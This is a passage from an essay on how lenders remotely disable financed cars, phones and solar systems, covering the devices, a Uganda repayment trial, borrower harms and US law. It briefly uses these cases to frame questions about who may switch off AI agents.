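# Remote disablement by creditors and what it teaches about AI off-switches

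## How lenders switch off cars, phones and solar systems from a distance

Remote disablement means making a product wholly or partly unusable with a remote command, without repossessing it. Lenders use it on cars, phones and home solar systems that people buy on credit. When a customer falls behind on payments, the car will not start, the phone can do little except make emergency calls, or the solar unit stops supplying power. The product normally works again once the customer pays.

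In 2013, Erin Hayes, who lived near Raleigh, North Carolina, forgot a payment on her used Kia, which she had bought with a loan from a car lot. When she tried to drive home from work, the car beeped loudly and would not start. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that the lender had installed a remote switch without her knowledge. After Hayes said she would try to pay, the lender turned the car back on for one hour, enough for the twenty-minute drive home, and warned that it would shut the car off again if she didn't pay. The same thing happened with her next car a couple of years later.

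Companies now hold a similar power over AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools, accounts or machines with limited step-by-step direction. The model provider runs the AI model an agent depends on, and the deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work for its own purposes. Either may be able to stop the agent while someone else is relying on it, as Hayes relied on her car. Lenders have had such switches for nearly thirty years, long enough for borrowers, courts and regulators to object, so there is a record to learn from. The comparison needs care because an AI agent can harm people outside the contract, which a financed phone rarely does.

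### What happens when a payment is late

Hayes's car was collateral, which is property that a lender may take if the borrower does not make the loan payments. Taking it is called repossession. A borrower who does not pay as the loan contract requires is in default, and "days past due" is the number of days since a missed payment was due.

USASF Servicing collected payments on car loans in the southeastern United States until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer lending, sued it. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2023), USASF counted a borrower as in default after one missed payment. Warning tones sounded for the first four days after the due date, and on the fifth day USASF disabled the car unless the borrower had promised to pay. Repossession normally followed at sixty days past due. CBS News'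 *Why the repo man can remotely shut off your car engine* described cars that other lenders could disable when a borrower was one day late.

So disablement came almost eight weeks before repossession. *Digital Collateral* (Gertler, Green and Wolfram, 2021) uses the term "lockout technology" for tools that disable collateral without repossessing it. A later paper by Gertler, Green and colleagues, *The Welfare Benefits of Pay-As-You-Go Financing*, describes disabling the collateral's "flow benefits", meaning the use its owner gets from it day to day. The borrower still has the car and still owes money on it, but cannot drive it.

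### Cars: the starter-interrupt device

A starter-interrupt device is wired into a car and can sound warnings or prevent the engine from starting when the lender sends a command. Dealers install most of them, in cars they sell to buyers whose credit scores rule out a traditional loan, according to a former installer in The Truth About Cars' *How 'Buy Here Pay Here' GPS Tracking Devices Work* (2017). Prices in 2017 generally started below $100. Some units also have GPS, which lets the lender locate the car for repossession.

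The device sounds warning tones before the lender disables the car. When the tones were active, a USASF borrower heard ten seconds of beeps every time the car was turned on or off. Easy Auto's *PassTime Frequently Asked Questions*, a dealer's notice to customers about devices from the Colorado maker PassTime, describes the tones as a reminder to contact the lender before the car stops starting. If the borrower neither pays nor promises to pay, the lender sends the disable command, the unit interrupts the ignition circuit, and the engine does not start the next time the driver turns the key. Easy Auto assures its customers that the device can never shut down a running vehicle. Atta-Krah's *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust* (2016) reports the same assurance from manufacturers, but also borrowers' accounts of cars that cut out while moving.

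A driver whose car has been remotely disabled can usually restart it for a day. Easy Auto's customers can request a 24-hour override through a phone app or from PassTime's support line, which stays open when the lender's office is closed. Atta-Krah describes a similar emergency code, which the lender gives to a borrower who has missed a payment but urgently needs the car.

Some devices instead stop the car unless the borrower keeps renewing permission. In the version Atta-Krah describes, the lender enters each payment into the manufacturer's web application, which generates a unique code. The borrower types this code into a remote control, and the unit resets for another payment period. F&I and Showroom's *Dealers and Lenders Use Starter-Interrupt Devices to Reduce Risk* (2004) described an earlier model with a dashboard keypad and a code that stopped working after a missed payment. These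 designs have little need for a network signal because the borrower brings the code to the car.

A car that a lender disables by remote command can still be driven until the command reaches it. AutoManager's *Disable Starter Through PassTime Is Not Instant*, a help page for dealers who use the company's software, warns that the success message on the dealer's screen means only that PassTime has accepted and queued the command. The starter changes state when the unit in the car next checks in, which may take a considerable time if the car is in a garage or a dead spot. A unit with a flat battery receives nothing. The delay also affects the command that turns the starter back on, so a borrower who has just paid may be left in an underground car park with a car that still will not start.

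### Phones: the device lock

A device lock is software that lets a lender restrict the functions of a financed phone, tablet or laptop. It has to be on the device from the beginning. With Samsung's lock, Knox Guard, the reseller registers the phone with Samsung, the lender approves it, and the phone enrols when it starts up (Samsung, *How Knox Guard works*). Samsung's *Knox Guard operational guide*, updated in July 2026, advises businesses to check that each phone is active in the system before handing it over, because otherwise Samsung cannot guarantee that the lock will work later.

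When a payment is overdue, the lender can turn on reminders and then lock the phone. Samsung recommends a lock message that gives the reason for the lock and the steps to undo it, and the lender can put a payment app on the lock screen. A lock that an administrator orders also blocks the camera, so the customer cannot pay by scanning a QR code. Google has built a comparable lock into Android, which the creditor's own app turns on and off. Android Developers' *DeviceLockManager* gives emergency calls as an example of what a locked phone can still do.

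Some lenders remove functions in stages but leave the essential ones working, a method known as gradual restriction. The Kenyan carrier Safaricom began selling phones on instalments with Google's lock in July 2020. According to 9to5Google, Safaricom limited use of the phone on the fourth day after a missed deadline and blocked all outgoing calls and texts on the seventh. At thirty days it barred the customer from further device loans and passed their details to a credit bureau.

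Once the customer pays, the lender can unlock the phone remotely. If the phone is offline, the customer gives the lender a passkey from the lock screen, the lender checks the payment and issues a PIN, and the customer types it in, as Samsung's *How to unlock a device using a PIN in Knox Guard* explains. After the last instalment, the lender can give up control altogether. On a Samsung phone this takes two days, during which the lender can still cancel, and afterwards the phone can't receive new restrictions.

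A phone that stays off the network would never receive a lock command, so Samsung has it lock itself. In Samsung's *Offline device lock*, dated July 2025, the lender chooses how many days the phone can be offline before it locks, from 3 to 200. The phone shows a warning beforehand, and connecting to a network resets the timer. By July 2026, according to the operational guide, this lock was switched on automatically for device-financing businesses, with no option to configure it. Samsung aims the policy at people who avoid the network on purpose, but the timer counts only days offline, so it can also lock the phone of someone who is up to date with payments and has spent a long time without coverage.

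### Solar systems: the pay-as-you-go lockout

With a pay-as-you-go lockout, the product stops working automatically when the time the customer has paid for runs out, and it stays off until the next payment. Sellers of solar systems enforce this either over a mobile network or with codes that the customer enters on a keypad, according to energypedia's *Pay-as-you-go Approaches (PAYGO)*.

In the keypad version, a very cheap device checks the codes itself. *How Pay-As-You-Go Product Activation Works*, by Angaza, a company that generates such codes, describes a solar home system with five buttons, a few blinking lights, no radio and less than 4 kilobytes of working memory. The unit must accept each code only once, or one payment would buy power forever, and it must refuse codes meant for other units, or friends could trade them. It must take codes in any order, so that a customer who has made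 two payments doesn't have to remember which came first. The time each code adds must also be proportional to the payment, so that a payment of 8 buys twice as much time as a payment of 4.

EnAccess' *Requirements for OpenPAYGO Tokens*, the specification for an open standard, adds that one code should be able to hold two years of use and that codes should be able to remove days as well as add them. A code can also turn off the pay-as-you-go mode, which would unlock a unit the customer has paid off.

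Loss of signal does not affect a unit without a radio, but the seller cannot reach the unit directly. To grant extra days in an emergency, the seller must get a code to the customer. The seller also cannot remove time already on the unit unless the customer types in a code that does so.

Phones can work the same way. M-KOPA, a company that began with solar systems in Kenya, sold a Samsung A12 for a deposit and 70 shillings (about 60 US cents) a day. A payment of 700 shillings bought ten days. If the customer had not topped up by day eleven, the phone locked except for emergency calls and payments. The plan lasted twelve months, after which the phone unlocked permanently, according to *M-KOPA*, a case study by the mobile operators' trade body, GSMA. Samsung's own pay-as-you-go phones leave the shop locked and become active only for the time the customer has bought. They do not have the offline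 lock, presumably because the expiry date makes it unnecessary.

### Who decides and who sends the command

Borrowers often have to deal with more than one company. "Buy here, pay here" dealers, who sell older cars mostly to subprime borrowers (people with weak credit records), lend the money themselves and usually keep the loans, Atta-Krah writes. Franchise dealers typically sell theirs to banks and finance companies within days, so the borrower may soon owe money to a company other than the dealer. The lender may also use a loan servicer to collect payments and keep the accounts.

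USASF was such a servicer. It set the rules for tones and disablement and activated the devices, which made it the switch-holder, the party that can issue the command. An affiliated buy-here-pay-here dealer with 31 outlets made the loans, and a separate vendor supplied the devices. Vendors and manufacturers prefer to describe themselves as only maintaining the system. AutoManager leaves the dealer to decide whether and when to disable a car, while its software sends the command and records who gave it and when. Samsung also places responsibility for controlling phones on the businesses that use Knox Guard. At M-KOPA, the lender's payment platform tracks repayments and automatically locks the phone when they stop.

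The division of control between vendors and lenders is less clear than the vendors' wording suggests. PassTime's support staff can help a stranded driver restart a car without the lender. Samsung, not the lenders, made the offline lock compulsory for financed phones. In a keypad solar system, the seller sets the price of a day's use and the unit switches itself off when the paid time runs out, so the decision to cut the power was in effect made when the customer signed the contract.

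### From one Denver dealer to millions of devices

The car device grew out of anti-theft equipment. According to PassTime's *30+ Years of Innovation* (2026), a dealer in north Denver in the late 1990s had financed a car for a nephew who was not paying, and asked the company's founders whether their technology could shut the car down. PassTime also claims to have been first. The date, at least, fits the account of Tom Hudson, a lawyer specialising in car finance, who told KCUR's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make The Loan Payment?* that he first heard of the devices in 1997, when buy-here-pay-here dealers were the main users.

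By 2014, about two million US vehicles had a device that let lenders disable them remotely. Electronic Design's *Technology comes for the repo man* reports that about one-quarter of subprime car loans involved one. Both figures come from the same New York Times article and are now old. In 2023 the CFPB wrote only that "many" auto lenders require such devices. PassTime's chief executive guessed in September 2026 that some 80% of subprime banks and dealers use this kind of technology. That guess can't be used to update the older count, because it includes plain GPS tracking and PassTime sells the technology.

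In Africa, M-KOPA launched in 2011, added phones in 2020 and had a million phone customers by the end of 2021. By October 2024 it had lent more than $1.5 billion to over 5 million customers across all its products, according to Kiprono (2024), in *What You Need to Know about Technology in M-KOPA Phones*. Worldwide sales of solar kits reached 10.2 million in 2025, according to *Record Sales Highlight Off-Grid Solar’s Critical Role in Electrification* by GOGLA, the off-grid solar industry's association. TaiyangNews' *GOGLA* reported that 5.11 million of these were pay-as-you-go, up 48% in a year and level with cash sales for the first time. Lenders also brought phone locking to India, where PaySpace Magazine's *Now banks can lock your phone* described Samsung restricting financed handsets. India later halted the practice and then regulated it.

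### Four questions for any off-switch

Remote disablement raises four questions that also apply to AI agents: who may stop the product, on what ground, how far the stop goes and how it is undone. Shutdown authority, the recognised right to order a stop, is separate from the technical ability to carry one out, and with an AI agent the provider, the deployer and a public authority might each claim it. Every mechanism described here is a stop for non-payment, which secures money owed or enforces a commercial term. AI agents also call for a stop for danger, which prevents or limits harm. Safaricom's customers lost functions over several days, while a disabled car is useless at once. A solar customer restores power by entering a code, but an agent halted halfway through a task may leave problems that switching it back on will not fix.

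## What the switch does for lenders and borrowers

A lender that locks a solar unit gains nothing it can sell. The unit stays on the customer's roof and keeps aging. The lock is useful only because the customer will pay to get the light back, so its value to the lender depends on what the borrower loses.

### Collateral the lender never collects

Ordinary collateral gives the lender something to sell after a default and gives the borrower a reason not to default. Gertler and colleagues separate these two effects in a model of lending secured by what they call "digital collateral". The model uses one number for the share of the product's cost that the lender recovers by taking it back, and another, λ (lambda), for the share of the product's usefulness that the borrower loses. In a remote Ugandan village, recovery may be close to zero because finding and reselling a small solar unit can cost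 more than the unit is worth. A lock can still bring λ close to 1.

Suppose the use of the product is worth v to the borrower, the payment due is p, and the lock removes a share λ of the use. A borrower who pays ends up with v − p, and one who doesn't pay keeps (1 − λ)v. The borrower therefore does at least as well by paying when λv is at least p. As an invented example, suppose a month of light is worth $10 and the payment is $6. A complete lock makes it worth paying. A lock that removes only half the use takes away $5 worth of light, which is less than the payment, so the borrower does better by not paying.

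A lock discourages what economists call strategic default, when a borrower could pay but chooses not to. It cannot make a borrower with no income that month pay, so the borrower loses electricity and the lender still receives nothing. For this reason, in the model, the strongest possible lock is not always best. A stronger lock makes lenders willing to serve more people, but it also destroys more value each time a household defaults through bad luck, and past some point borrowers as a group can end up worse off.

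Repossession is slower and more final than a remote lock. The lender pays to find and collect the product, and the borrower loses it for good, often along with the deposit. The lender can apply a lock at little cost and easily reverse it.

A pay-as-you-go solar customer already has the panel and battery at home and is buying them on credit. When the lender disables the system, it blocks electricity that would cost it nothing to provide. This differs from prepaid airtime or electricity, which feels similar, because a prepaid seller withholds something it has not yet supplied.

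A late fee adds to the debt and brings the lender money, but in the Mexican phone contracts that Gertler and colleagues studied later, a missed payment doesn't change the number or size of the remaining payments. The customer only loses the use of the phone until the next payment. Other contracts are stricter. In *Consumer Protection Insights*, a report for the solar association GOGLA, Rozas and Mendelson describe a real estate broker they call Nathaniel, who missed two weeks of payments. His supplier required him to pay the two weeks' arrears before it would restore his light. By the time he had paid, he owed for another day, and after he paid for that too, the light still didn't come on. He told the company to take the system away, and he also lost his deposit.

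### The Uganda trial

It is hard to tell from ordinary lending records whether locks improve repayment, because lenders that use locks also tend to pick different customers and offer different terms. Gertler and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial with Fenix International, then the largest supplier of solar home systems in Uganda. Fenix already made cash loans for school fees to customers who had finished paying for their solar units. The unit served as collateral again for the new loan, and Fenix locked it if the customer fell behind.

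In May 2019 the researchers sent text messages to 27,081 customers who had paid off their units, and 3,300 replied that they wanted a loan. The loan was for 300,000 Ugandan shillings, about $81. It required a deposit of 50,000 shillings, followed by a week's grace and then 100 daily payments of 3,000 shillings. The researchers divided the 3,300 at random into four groups:

- The secured group got an offer of a loan with the lock.
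- The unsecured group got the same offer without the lock.
- The "surprise unsecured" group got an offer with the lock, but Fenix dropped the lock for those who accepted.
- The control group got no offer.

The surprise group, who accepted a locked loan but got one without a lock, makes it possible to separate two explanations for better repayment. The lock may reduce adverse selection, the tendency of bad risks to be the keenest borrowers, because people who expect to default may turn down a locked loan, leaving the lender with safer customers. It may also reduce moral hazard by making the same customer try harder to pay. The secured and surprise groups both accepted a locked loan, so a difference in repayment between them must come from behaviour. Neither the surprise group nor the unsecured group had a lock, so a difference between those two must come from who accepted each offer.

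Of the customers the call centre reached, 44% took the secured loan and 51% took the unsecured one. After 200 days, 66% of secured borrowers had repaid in full, against 47% of unsecured borrowers. About two-thirds of that 19-point gain came from behaviour and one-third from selection, although the selection effect on repayment was not statistically significant on its own. Some of the surprise group learned before paying the deposit that they would have no lock, which blurs the comparison, but behaviour still explained most of the gain when the researchers excluded those households. Every borrower got the same text messages before and after each due date, so the lock did more than remind people to pay.

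Among customers who had been slow to pay for their solar units, almost all the improvement came from behaviour, while among the better payers it came from selection. Everyone in both groups had already paid off one loan, so selection would probably matter more among new customers.

The lock reduced the lender's losses on what were very bad loans. Gertler and colleagues report in the abstract of the published study that it raised the annual rate of return by 49 percentage points. Their 2023 draft gave a gain of 38 points, with the secured loans still losing 3.7% a month on average, compared with 6.9% for the unsecured ones. Fenix had relaxed its usual rules for the trial. It normally offered loans of this size only to customers who had paid for their units on time and had already repaid smaller school-fee loans. Its school-fee loans from the year before had earned 5.1% a month, which suggests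 that Fenix still needed to choose its borrowers even with the lock.

In a household with three school-age children, the offer of a loan raised each child's chance of being enrolled from 88% to 91%, and school spending per child rose by 26%. These gains were similar with and without the lock, so they came from the credit. The argument for the lock is that unsecured loans lost too much money for any commercial lender to offer them.

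The median household with a secured loan had its unit locked, and so went without the light it provided, for 50 of the first 200 days. The researchers found no sign that borrowers sold more assets, suffered more financial shocks or worried more about coping with them.

### What a lender can do with fewer defaults

Lenders care so much about reducing defaults because each default raises the amount they must collect from other borrowers. A hypothetical lender that makes 100 loans of $100 and spends another $10 on each in funding and running costs needs to collect $11,000 to break even. If 20 borrowers default and pay nothing, the other 80 must each pay $137.50. If a lock cuts the defaults to 10, the remaining 90 must each pay only about $122.

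The lender could instead keep the price at $137.50 and lend to riskier people. In a group where 40 out of 100 would default without a lock, each of the 60 who paid would owe $183, which may be more than anyone would agree to. If the lock halves defaults in this group as well, 80 people pay and $137.50 is enough.

The lender doesn't have to pass the saving on to borrowers. According to Gertler and colleagues, the Mexican phone lender, which had little direct competition at the time, earned a return of between 143% and 201% a year. The lender had offered about 30,000 consumers randomly chosen prices and minimum deposits, without varying the lock, and the researchers fitted a model to what people chose and how they repaid. In that model, being able to buy a phone this way was worth as much to consumers as a 3.4% rise in income. The model also predicted that if competition had pushed the lender's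 return down to 25%, financing costs would have fallen by 14% and deposits by 48%, and the benefit would have risen to 6.0% of income.

The 3.4% figure is an upper bound because it is measured against having no credit, and some customers could have borrowed elsewhere. The estimate also assumes that people judge correctly whether they can afford the phone, which critics of the switch doubt.

### Access to credit and the ability to pay

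Car dealers argue most directly that the switch widens access to credit. An article in Auto Dealer Today points out that people often need a car to take a better job across town, and that many buyers with damaged credit would get no loan without a starter-interrupt device. Disabling a car also spares the buyer the towing and storage charges of repossession. The article concedes that consumer advocates will want proof that these benefits are more than "industry smoke and mirrors", and it urges dealers to give better terms to customers who pay reliably and to report their good records to credit bureaus.

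Atta-Krah accepts that the device lowers the lender's risk, but objects that subprime lenders use it as a substitute for checking whether the buyer can afford the car. One of Atta-Krah's examples, taken from the Los Angeles Times, is a mother of three who earned $27,000 a year and agreed to pay $3,000 down and $387 a month at 20.7% interest. After a year and a half, she defaulted on payments that no device could have made affordable. She said she had no choice about the terms, and Atta-Krah thinks most buyers have no real choice about accepting a device either, even when the contract states that they are free to shop elsewhere. Atta-Krah proposes that lenders decide on the loan as if the device did not exist, and use it only when collecting payments.

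That remedy would lose much of the benefit found in Uganda. If a lock makes some people repay who otherwise would not, a lender who ignores it when deciding on the loan will refuse customers it could have served. But the trial also supports part of the criticism, since a third of the secured borrowers had not finished paying after 200 days and the loans made under looser rules lost money. Lenders can also screen borrowers without locks. *Screening with Cash Deposits in Digital Credit Markets*, by Gertler, Green and Wolfram, reports another randomised trial, in which asking for a refundable cash deposit deterred riskier borrowers and substantially improved repayment.

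A lender that loses money on bad loans has its own reason to check what customers can afford, but some car dealers have less reason to. Atta-Krah describes buy-here-pay-here dealers who repeatedly repossess a car after a default and resell it to another subprime buyer, sometimes at a higher price. The Ugandan lender could not do this with an old solar unit. In Gertler and colleagues' model, easier recovery leads a lender with no competitors to raise its price and accept more defaults, while a stronger lock reduces strategic defaults. A starter-interrupt device with GPS both makes recovery easier and strengthens the lock, so the Ugandan results may not carry over to American used cars. Atta-Krah reports that more than 8% of subprime car loans made in early 2014 were delinquent by November, but that figure combines cars with and without devices, so it can't show whether the results carry over.

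### Nights in the dark

Borrowers often describe harms that are not financial, such as shame. CGAP, a World Bank-hosted group that studies financial services for poor people, gives an example in *Remote Lockouts*. Harima bought a solar system in eastern Uganda and liked having a light outside her house. When she missed a payment, the company turned the system off, and her neighbours could see from the dark house that she had no money. She felt ashamed, even though nobody had misled her about the terms.

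CGAP also reports a survey of 1,327 Ugandans by the research firm L-IFT. After interviewers described pay-as-you-go solar, 63% said it would make them more interested in buying. The figure fell to 40% after the interviewers explained the lock. Some people said a lockout would force them to borrow or buy kerosene, making it harder to catch up on payments. Others asked what compensation they would get for the nights without light if they eventually paid in full.

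The trial found no general worsening in household finances, which answers one of these worries, but it did not measure shame. The results suggest that borrowers who have experienced a lock take it seriously, because the households that valued their electricity most were less willing to accept the secured loan than the unsecured one.

When CGAP wrote, before the trial, the head of a firm that analyses solar lenders' risk said he had seen no data showing that lockouts did much for repayment. The trial has since provided some. FinBox also cites a collections firm's figure that Indian phone-loan defaults rose 20% month on month after India halted locking, though such a firm has an interest in the subject. CGAP's main arguments for the lock were that very few lenders had built a large solar business without one and that it lets customers pay irregularly without losing the product.

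Its more serious doubt is about products that people use to earn a living, because turning off a motorcycle taxi or an irrigation pump takes away the income that would have repaid the loan. The dealers' argument has the same problem. A buyer who needs the car to get to work will try very hard to keep it running, but may lose the job if the car is disabled.

The phone study compared several ways of softening the lock. Letting customers miss a few payments before the phone locked raised the benefit to consumers by 5% to 14%, even though prices rose to cover it. Too much leniency made the loans expensive enough to put people off. Locking only some functions, or locking for part of the week, left consumers worse off than a complete lock, because repayment fell and prices rose. Longer lockouts and late fees did not help either. These results come from a model of phones sold at competitive prices,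 which does not account for what a neighbour can see or for emergencies. They favour a grace period before the lock and count against gradual restriction as a way of making credit cheaper.

### The solar industry's consumer protection code

GOGLA launched a consumer protection code in 2018, and by its count 100 organisations have since adopted it. The code has six principles, including transparency, responsible sales and fair treatment, plus a section on management, and 37 indicators for judging a company against them. One indicator, which covers loans like those in the Uganda trial, requires a company to get the customer's informed consent before using the product as collateral for something else. CGAP's *As PAYGo Moves Beyond Solar, Addressing Risks Can Ensure Impact* warns that locking a phone its owner has fully paid for, over a later loan the owner did not understand, could look like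 ransomware. CGAP supports safeguards but opposes a ban.

Companies began by scoring themselves, and the six that tried it while GOGLA was developing the code generally gave themselves high marks. Rozas and Mendelson warn that these scores are subjective and that nobody should use them to compare companies or set an industry benchmark, since a low score may only mean that the manager was more self-critical. A company can still use them to find its weak points and see whether it improves.

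Interviews with about 60 customers of four suppliers revealed problems that a manager filling in a form could easily miss. A shopkeeper the report calls Elijah had paid cash for his system, but more than a year later it stopped working because he had not paid for a health insurance policy he didn't know he had. The company restored the light the same day. The interviewers sought out customers with bad experiences, so these cases show what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

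Outside assessments are more informative. For GOGLA's *Setting the Baseline for Standards of Consumer Protection* (2025), the rating agency MFR visited offices and shops, interviewed staff and held group discussions with customers in five African countries. Overall scores ranged from 47% to 66%. The baseline draws on only about ten assessments of companies that had volunteered, so the rest of the industry may do worse. The overall score weights every indicator equally, so advice on disposing of old batteries counts as much as checking whether a customer can afford the loan.

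The companies scored 39% on that check. Sales agents usually took a customer's ability to make a down payment as evidence that they could afford the rest. Rozas and Mendelson give the example of an elderly woman they call Elisabeth, who told an agent that she could not afford a system. The agent told her to gather what money she could and they would work something out. She ran out of money after three months, and the company took the system back. GOGLA acknowledges that light checks are partly to blame when customers don't repay, and Atta-Krah makes a similar complaint about American car lenders.

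The companies scored much better, 89%, on finding a solution for customers who hit a financial shock. Most let customers start paying again without first clearing their arrears, and a typical 30-month contract took 50 months to pay off. They scored 11% on keeping customers supplied if the company fails. A keypad unit needs a new code after every payment, so if the supplier closes, a customer with a working panel and battery and the money to pay could have no way to get a code.

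## Where the right to disable comes from and when it ends

A lender with a working switch can disable a car at any time, but it has the right to do so only if the law or the loan contract gives it one. Oscar Fabela Jr. and his date came out of a film to find that his car would not start. His creditor had disabled it remotely, believing he was late with a payment, although he was up to date. According to Law360's *Starter Interrupters Expose Lenders To SCRA Risks* (2014), the pair spent the rest of the evening finding a way around the device. Because Fabela was not in default, the creditor had no right to disable his car.

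### Self-help and breach of the peace

A creditor normally has to win in court before taking a debtor's property. Secured lenders in the United States often don't have to, because Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that all fifty states have enacted, allows self-help, which means enforcing a claim without first going to court. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), which wants separate rules for consumers, points out that Article 9's repossession rules are nearly the same for a big company's oil rig and a consumer's ten-year-old car.

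The Arizona Legislature's *Secured party's right to take possession after default* has the standard wording of Section 9-609. After default, the lender may take possession of the collateral. It may also, "without removal", make equipment unusable and dispose of collateral on the debtor's premises. It can do these things without going to court only if it avoids a "breach of the peace".

The Code does not define that phrase. The drafters' official comment, printed in the D.C. Code, leaves its meaning to the courts, which have not all interpreted it the same way. The typical concern is a confrontation, such as a repossession agent towing a car while its owner objects. The comment adds that courts should hold a lender responsible for contractors who act on its behalf, and that the section does not let a lender bring a police officer. A borrower cannot waive the protection in the contract.

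Lenders like remote disablement partly because it avoids a confrontation with the debtor in the driveway. For the same reason, the rule against breaching the peace, which was developed for repossession agents, restricts it less. The drafters did think that disabling could breach the peace, though. The older version of Article 9 applied the rule only to taking possession, and the current version extends it to making equipment unusable. The current version also explicitly requires the debtor to be in default first.

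### Why "equipment" leaves out most financed cars

The drafters had heavy machinery in mind. According to the same comment, removing a large machine from a factory and storing it until a sale may be impractical or too expensive, so the lender can disable it where it stands.

"Equipment" is also a narrower term in the Code than in ordinary speech. CALI's *Official Comments to New Article 9*, a legal education group's copy of the drafters' notes, lists four mutually exclusive types of goods: consumer goods, equipment, farm products and inventory. Goods that people buy mainly for personal, family or household use are consumer goods, so they cannot be equipment. The provision on making equipment unusable therefore does not cover Erin Hayes's Kia or a family's phone, though it would cover the same Kia if a courier firm had bought it for deliveries.

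A lender's power to repossess a car does not seem to include the power to disable it. If it did, the drafters would not have needed a separate clause for disabling, and they limited that clause to equipment. Disabling is also not simply a milder form of repossession, because a lender that repossesses and sells a car has to notify the borrower before the sale and hand over any surplus, while a lender that only disables it can keep up the pressure without doing either. A lender can still argue that the power to take a car away must include the smaller power to leave it in place and stop it from starting. North Carolina officials seem to read the law this way. A spokeswoman for the state's Department of Justice told Pew Charitable Trusts that the state's repossession law lets a lender make a car inoperative if the borrower misses payments.

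The contract is a firmer basis for the right to disable. Article 9 lets a lender use rights the borrower has agreed to, within limits the borrower cannot waive. For most consumer cars and phones, the right comes mainly from a clause in the loan agreement.

Nevada removed some of the doubt by defining a remote shutoff as a repossession. This gives borrowers more legal protection, but it may also mean that a shutoff appears as a repossession on their credit reports. Nicole Munro, a lawyer who advises makers of the devices, told Pew that this does not happen outside Nevada.

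### Consent in the paperwork

If the right comes from a contract, it matters what the borrower knew when signing. According to *No Go*, an article from the University of North Carolina's law journals, buyers have usually consented to the device, but the consent is typically buried in paperwork. The article predicts that courts will enforce it anyway, because the US Supreme Court has enforced arbitration clauses in the fine print of consumer contracts. Atta-Krah adds that about 80% of consumers get their car loans through a dealer, who can add conditions and press the buyer to decide on extra products within minutes.

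Toni Hampton's purchase shows that a signature is weak evidence that a buyer understood the deal. In June 2002 she bought a 1988 Chrysler from an Arkansas dealer, paying $300 down and signing a note and security agreement for the rest. The car had a keypad device called a PayTeck that kept it from starting unless she entered a new code every month. Hampton later testified that she thought the device was an anti-theft system for her own benefit. She learned about the monthly codes when she made her first payment.

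Under Connecticut's version of section 9-609, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces, a lender may use "electronic self-help" against a consumer only if the consumer has separately agreed to a term allowing it. For a business borrower, a specific clause in the main contract is enough. Electronic self-help also includes locating collateral electronically, so a lender needs the same agreement before tracking a car by GPS to repossess it.

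A separate agreement would probably have told Hampton what the keypad was for. It would not have given her another lender to choose from.

### One day late

Roy Glenn, a 77-year-old veteran in Pennsylvania, leased a 2017 Nissan Rogue from Ed's Used Car Rental. His payment was due on the first of each month, with no grace period, and the lease indicated that Ed's would disable the car if he missed a payment. He missed the payment due on 1 November 2025, and Ed's shut off the car the next morning.

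In *In re Glenn*, decided in April 2026, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered Ed's to pay more than $29,000 for this because Glenn had filed for bankruptcy on 31 October. The court did not rule that one day was too short, and without the bankruptcy the contract would have favored Ed's.

Article 9 treats loans much the same way. It requires a default but lets the contract define it, and it sets no minimum number of days past due before a lender may act. *No Go* objects that even three days is hardly enough time for most people to arrange other transport. That is a good argument for a law requiring notice, but a short deadline is hard to call a breach of the peace.

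### A driver left somewhere unsafe

The peace requirement fits this case better. *No Go* argues that a lender may breach the peace by shutting off a car while someone is driving it or idling in it, or by stranding the driver somewhere unsafe. A lender whose device has GPS will find it harder to use the obvious defence that the person who sent the command did not know where the car was.

Hampton was stranded at a petrol station at about 12:45 in the morning, after a shift at a juvenile detention centre. The owner would not let her leave the car in front of a pump, so she and a colleague pushed it aside and left it overnight. Nobody attacked anyone or broke into anything, so a court might well find no traditional breach of the peace.

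Colorado uses a different test. According to FindLaw's *Secured party's right to take possession after default*, a lender may not shut off a program or device built into the collateral if it could reasonably foresee that this would cause "immediate injury" to people or property. A lender that does so anyway is liable to anyone whose injury was a foreseeable result, which could include another driver who has no contract with the lender. A second provision, in Public.Law's *C.R.S. Section 4-9-629*, applies the ban to motor vehicles regardless of what the contract allows and extends it to companies that lease cars.

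The word "immediate" limits the rule. The rule clearly covers a car that stops on a motorway, but it may not cover Hampton's night at the petrol station, even if someone had robbed her an hour later.

### Notice rules and military service

California regulates the time before the shutoff. Section 2983.37 of its Civil Code, in FindLaw's text, applies to buy-here-pay-here dealers. At the time of sale, the dealer must give the buyer a written notice that the car has a starter-interrupt device and that the dealer can use it to shut the car down. The notice must also tell the buyer to expect:

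- a warning five days before the dealer disables the car if payments are weekly, or ten days before on any other contract;
- a final warning at least 48 hours before, with an explanation of how it will arrive;
- the ability to start a disabled car in an emergency for at least 24 hours after the first shutoff.

The dealer must offer a choice of warning methods, including a call, an email or a text where available. Each violation is a misdemeanour with a fine of up to $2,000. The earlier rule, which the California Legislature's *AB 265* (2015) proposed to amend, gave buyers only the 48-hour warning. The section's main gap is that it applies only to buy-here-pay-here dealers, so it doesn't cover a bank that buys a loan from a franchise dealer.

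A lender in Connecticut must wait fifteen days after giving notice before disabling a product. The notice must state what the borrower has done wrong and give the name, address and telephone number of a person to contact. This gives the borrower time to dispute a mistake like the one made about Fabela. If the lender breaks the rules, the borrower can recover losses caused by the shutoff, including consequential losses that the contract tried to exclude, which might include lost wages. Even after proper notice, a lender may not disable the product if it has reason to know that doing so will cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest that substantially affects third parties. Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023) has matching rules for consumer leases, in force since July 2003.

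Most states had no rules this specific when Pew surveyed them in 2018. Pew counted about half a dozen with rules on the devices, and most of those rules required 24 or 48 hours' notice. New York's new law required lenders to tell borrowers about an installed device by certified mail. According to *No Go*, Wisconsin prohibits the devices.

Federal law gives members of the armed forces stronger protection. Under section 532 of the Servicemembers Civil Relief Act, if a borrower made a payment before entering active duty, the creditor needs a court order to end an instalment contract or repossess the car while the borrower is serving.

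In 2014, it was unclear whether a remote shutoff counts as repossession. In the Law360 article, four lawyers at the firm BuckleySandler wrote that they knew of no case on the point and saw good arguments that it does not count, since the borrower keeps the car. The opposing argument is that requiring a creditor to get a judge's permission before towing a soldier's car would protect very little if the creditor could stop the car from starting with a phone app. The lawyers advised lenders to be careful, because mistakes are expensive. In a 2012 settlement over repossessions, Capital One had to pay each affected borrower at least $10,000, plus any equity lost in the car and interest on that equity. In such settlements, regulators insist on compensation even when the creditor did not know that the borrower was on active duty.

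### Suppliers that switched off business software

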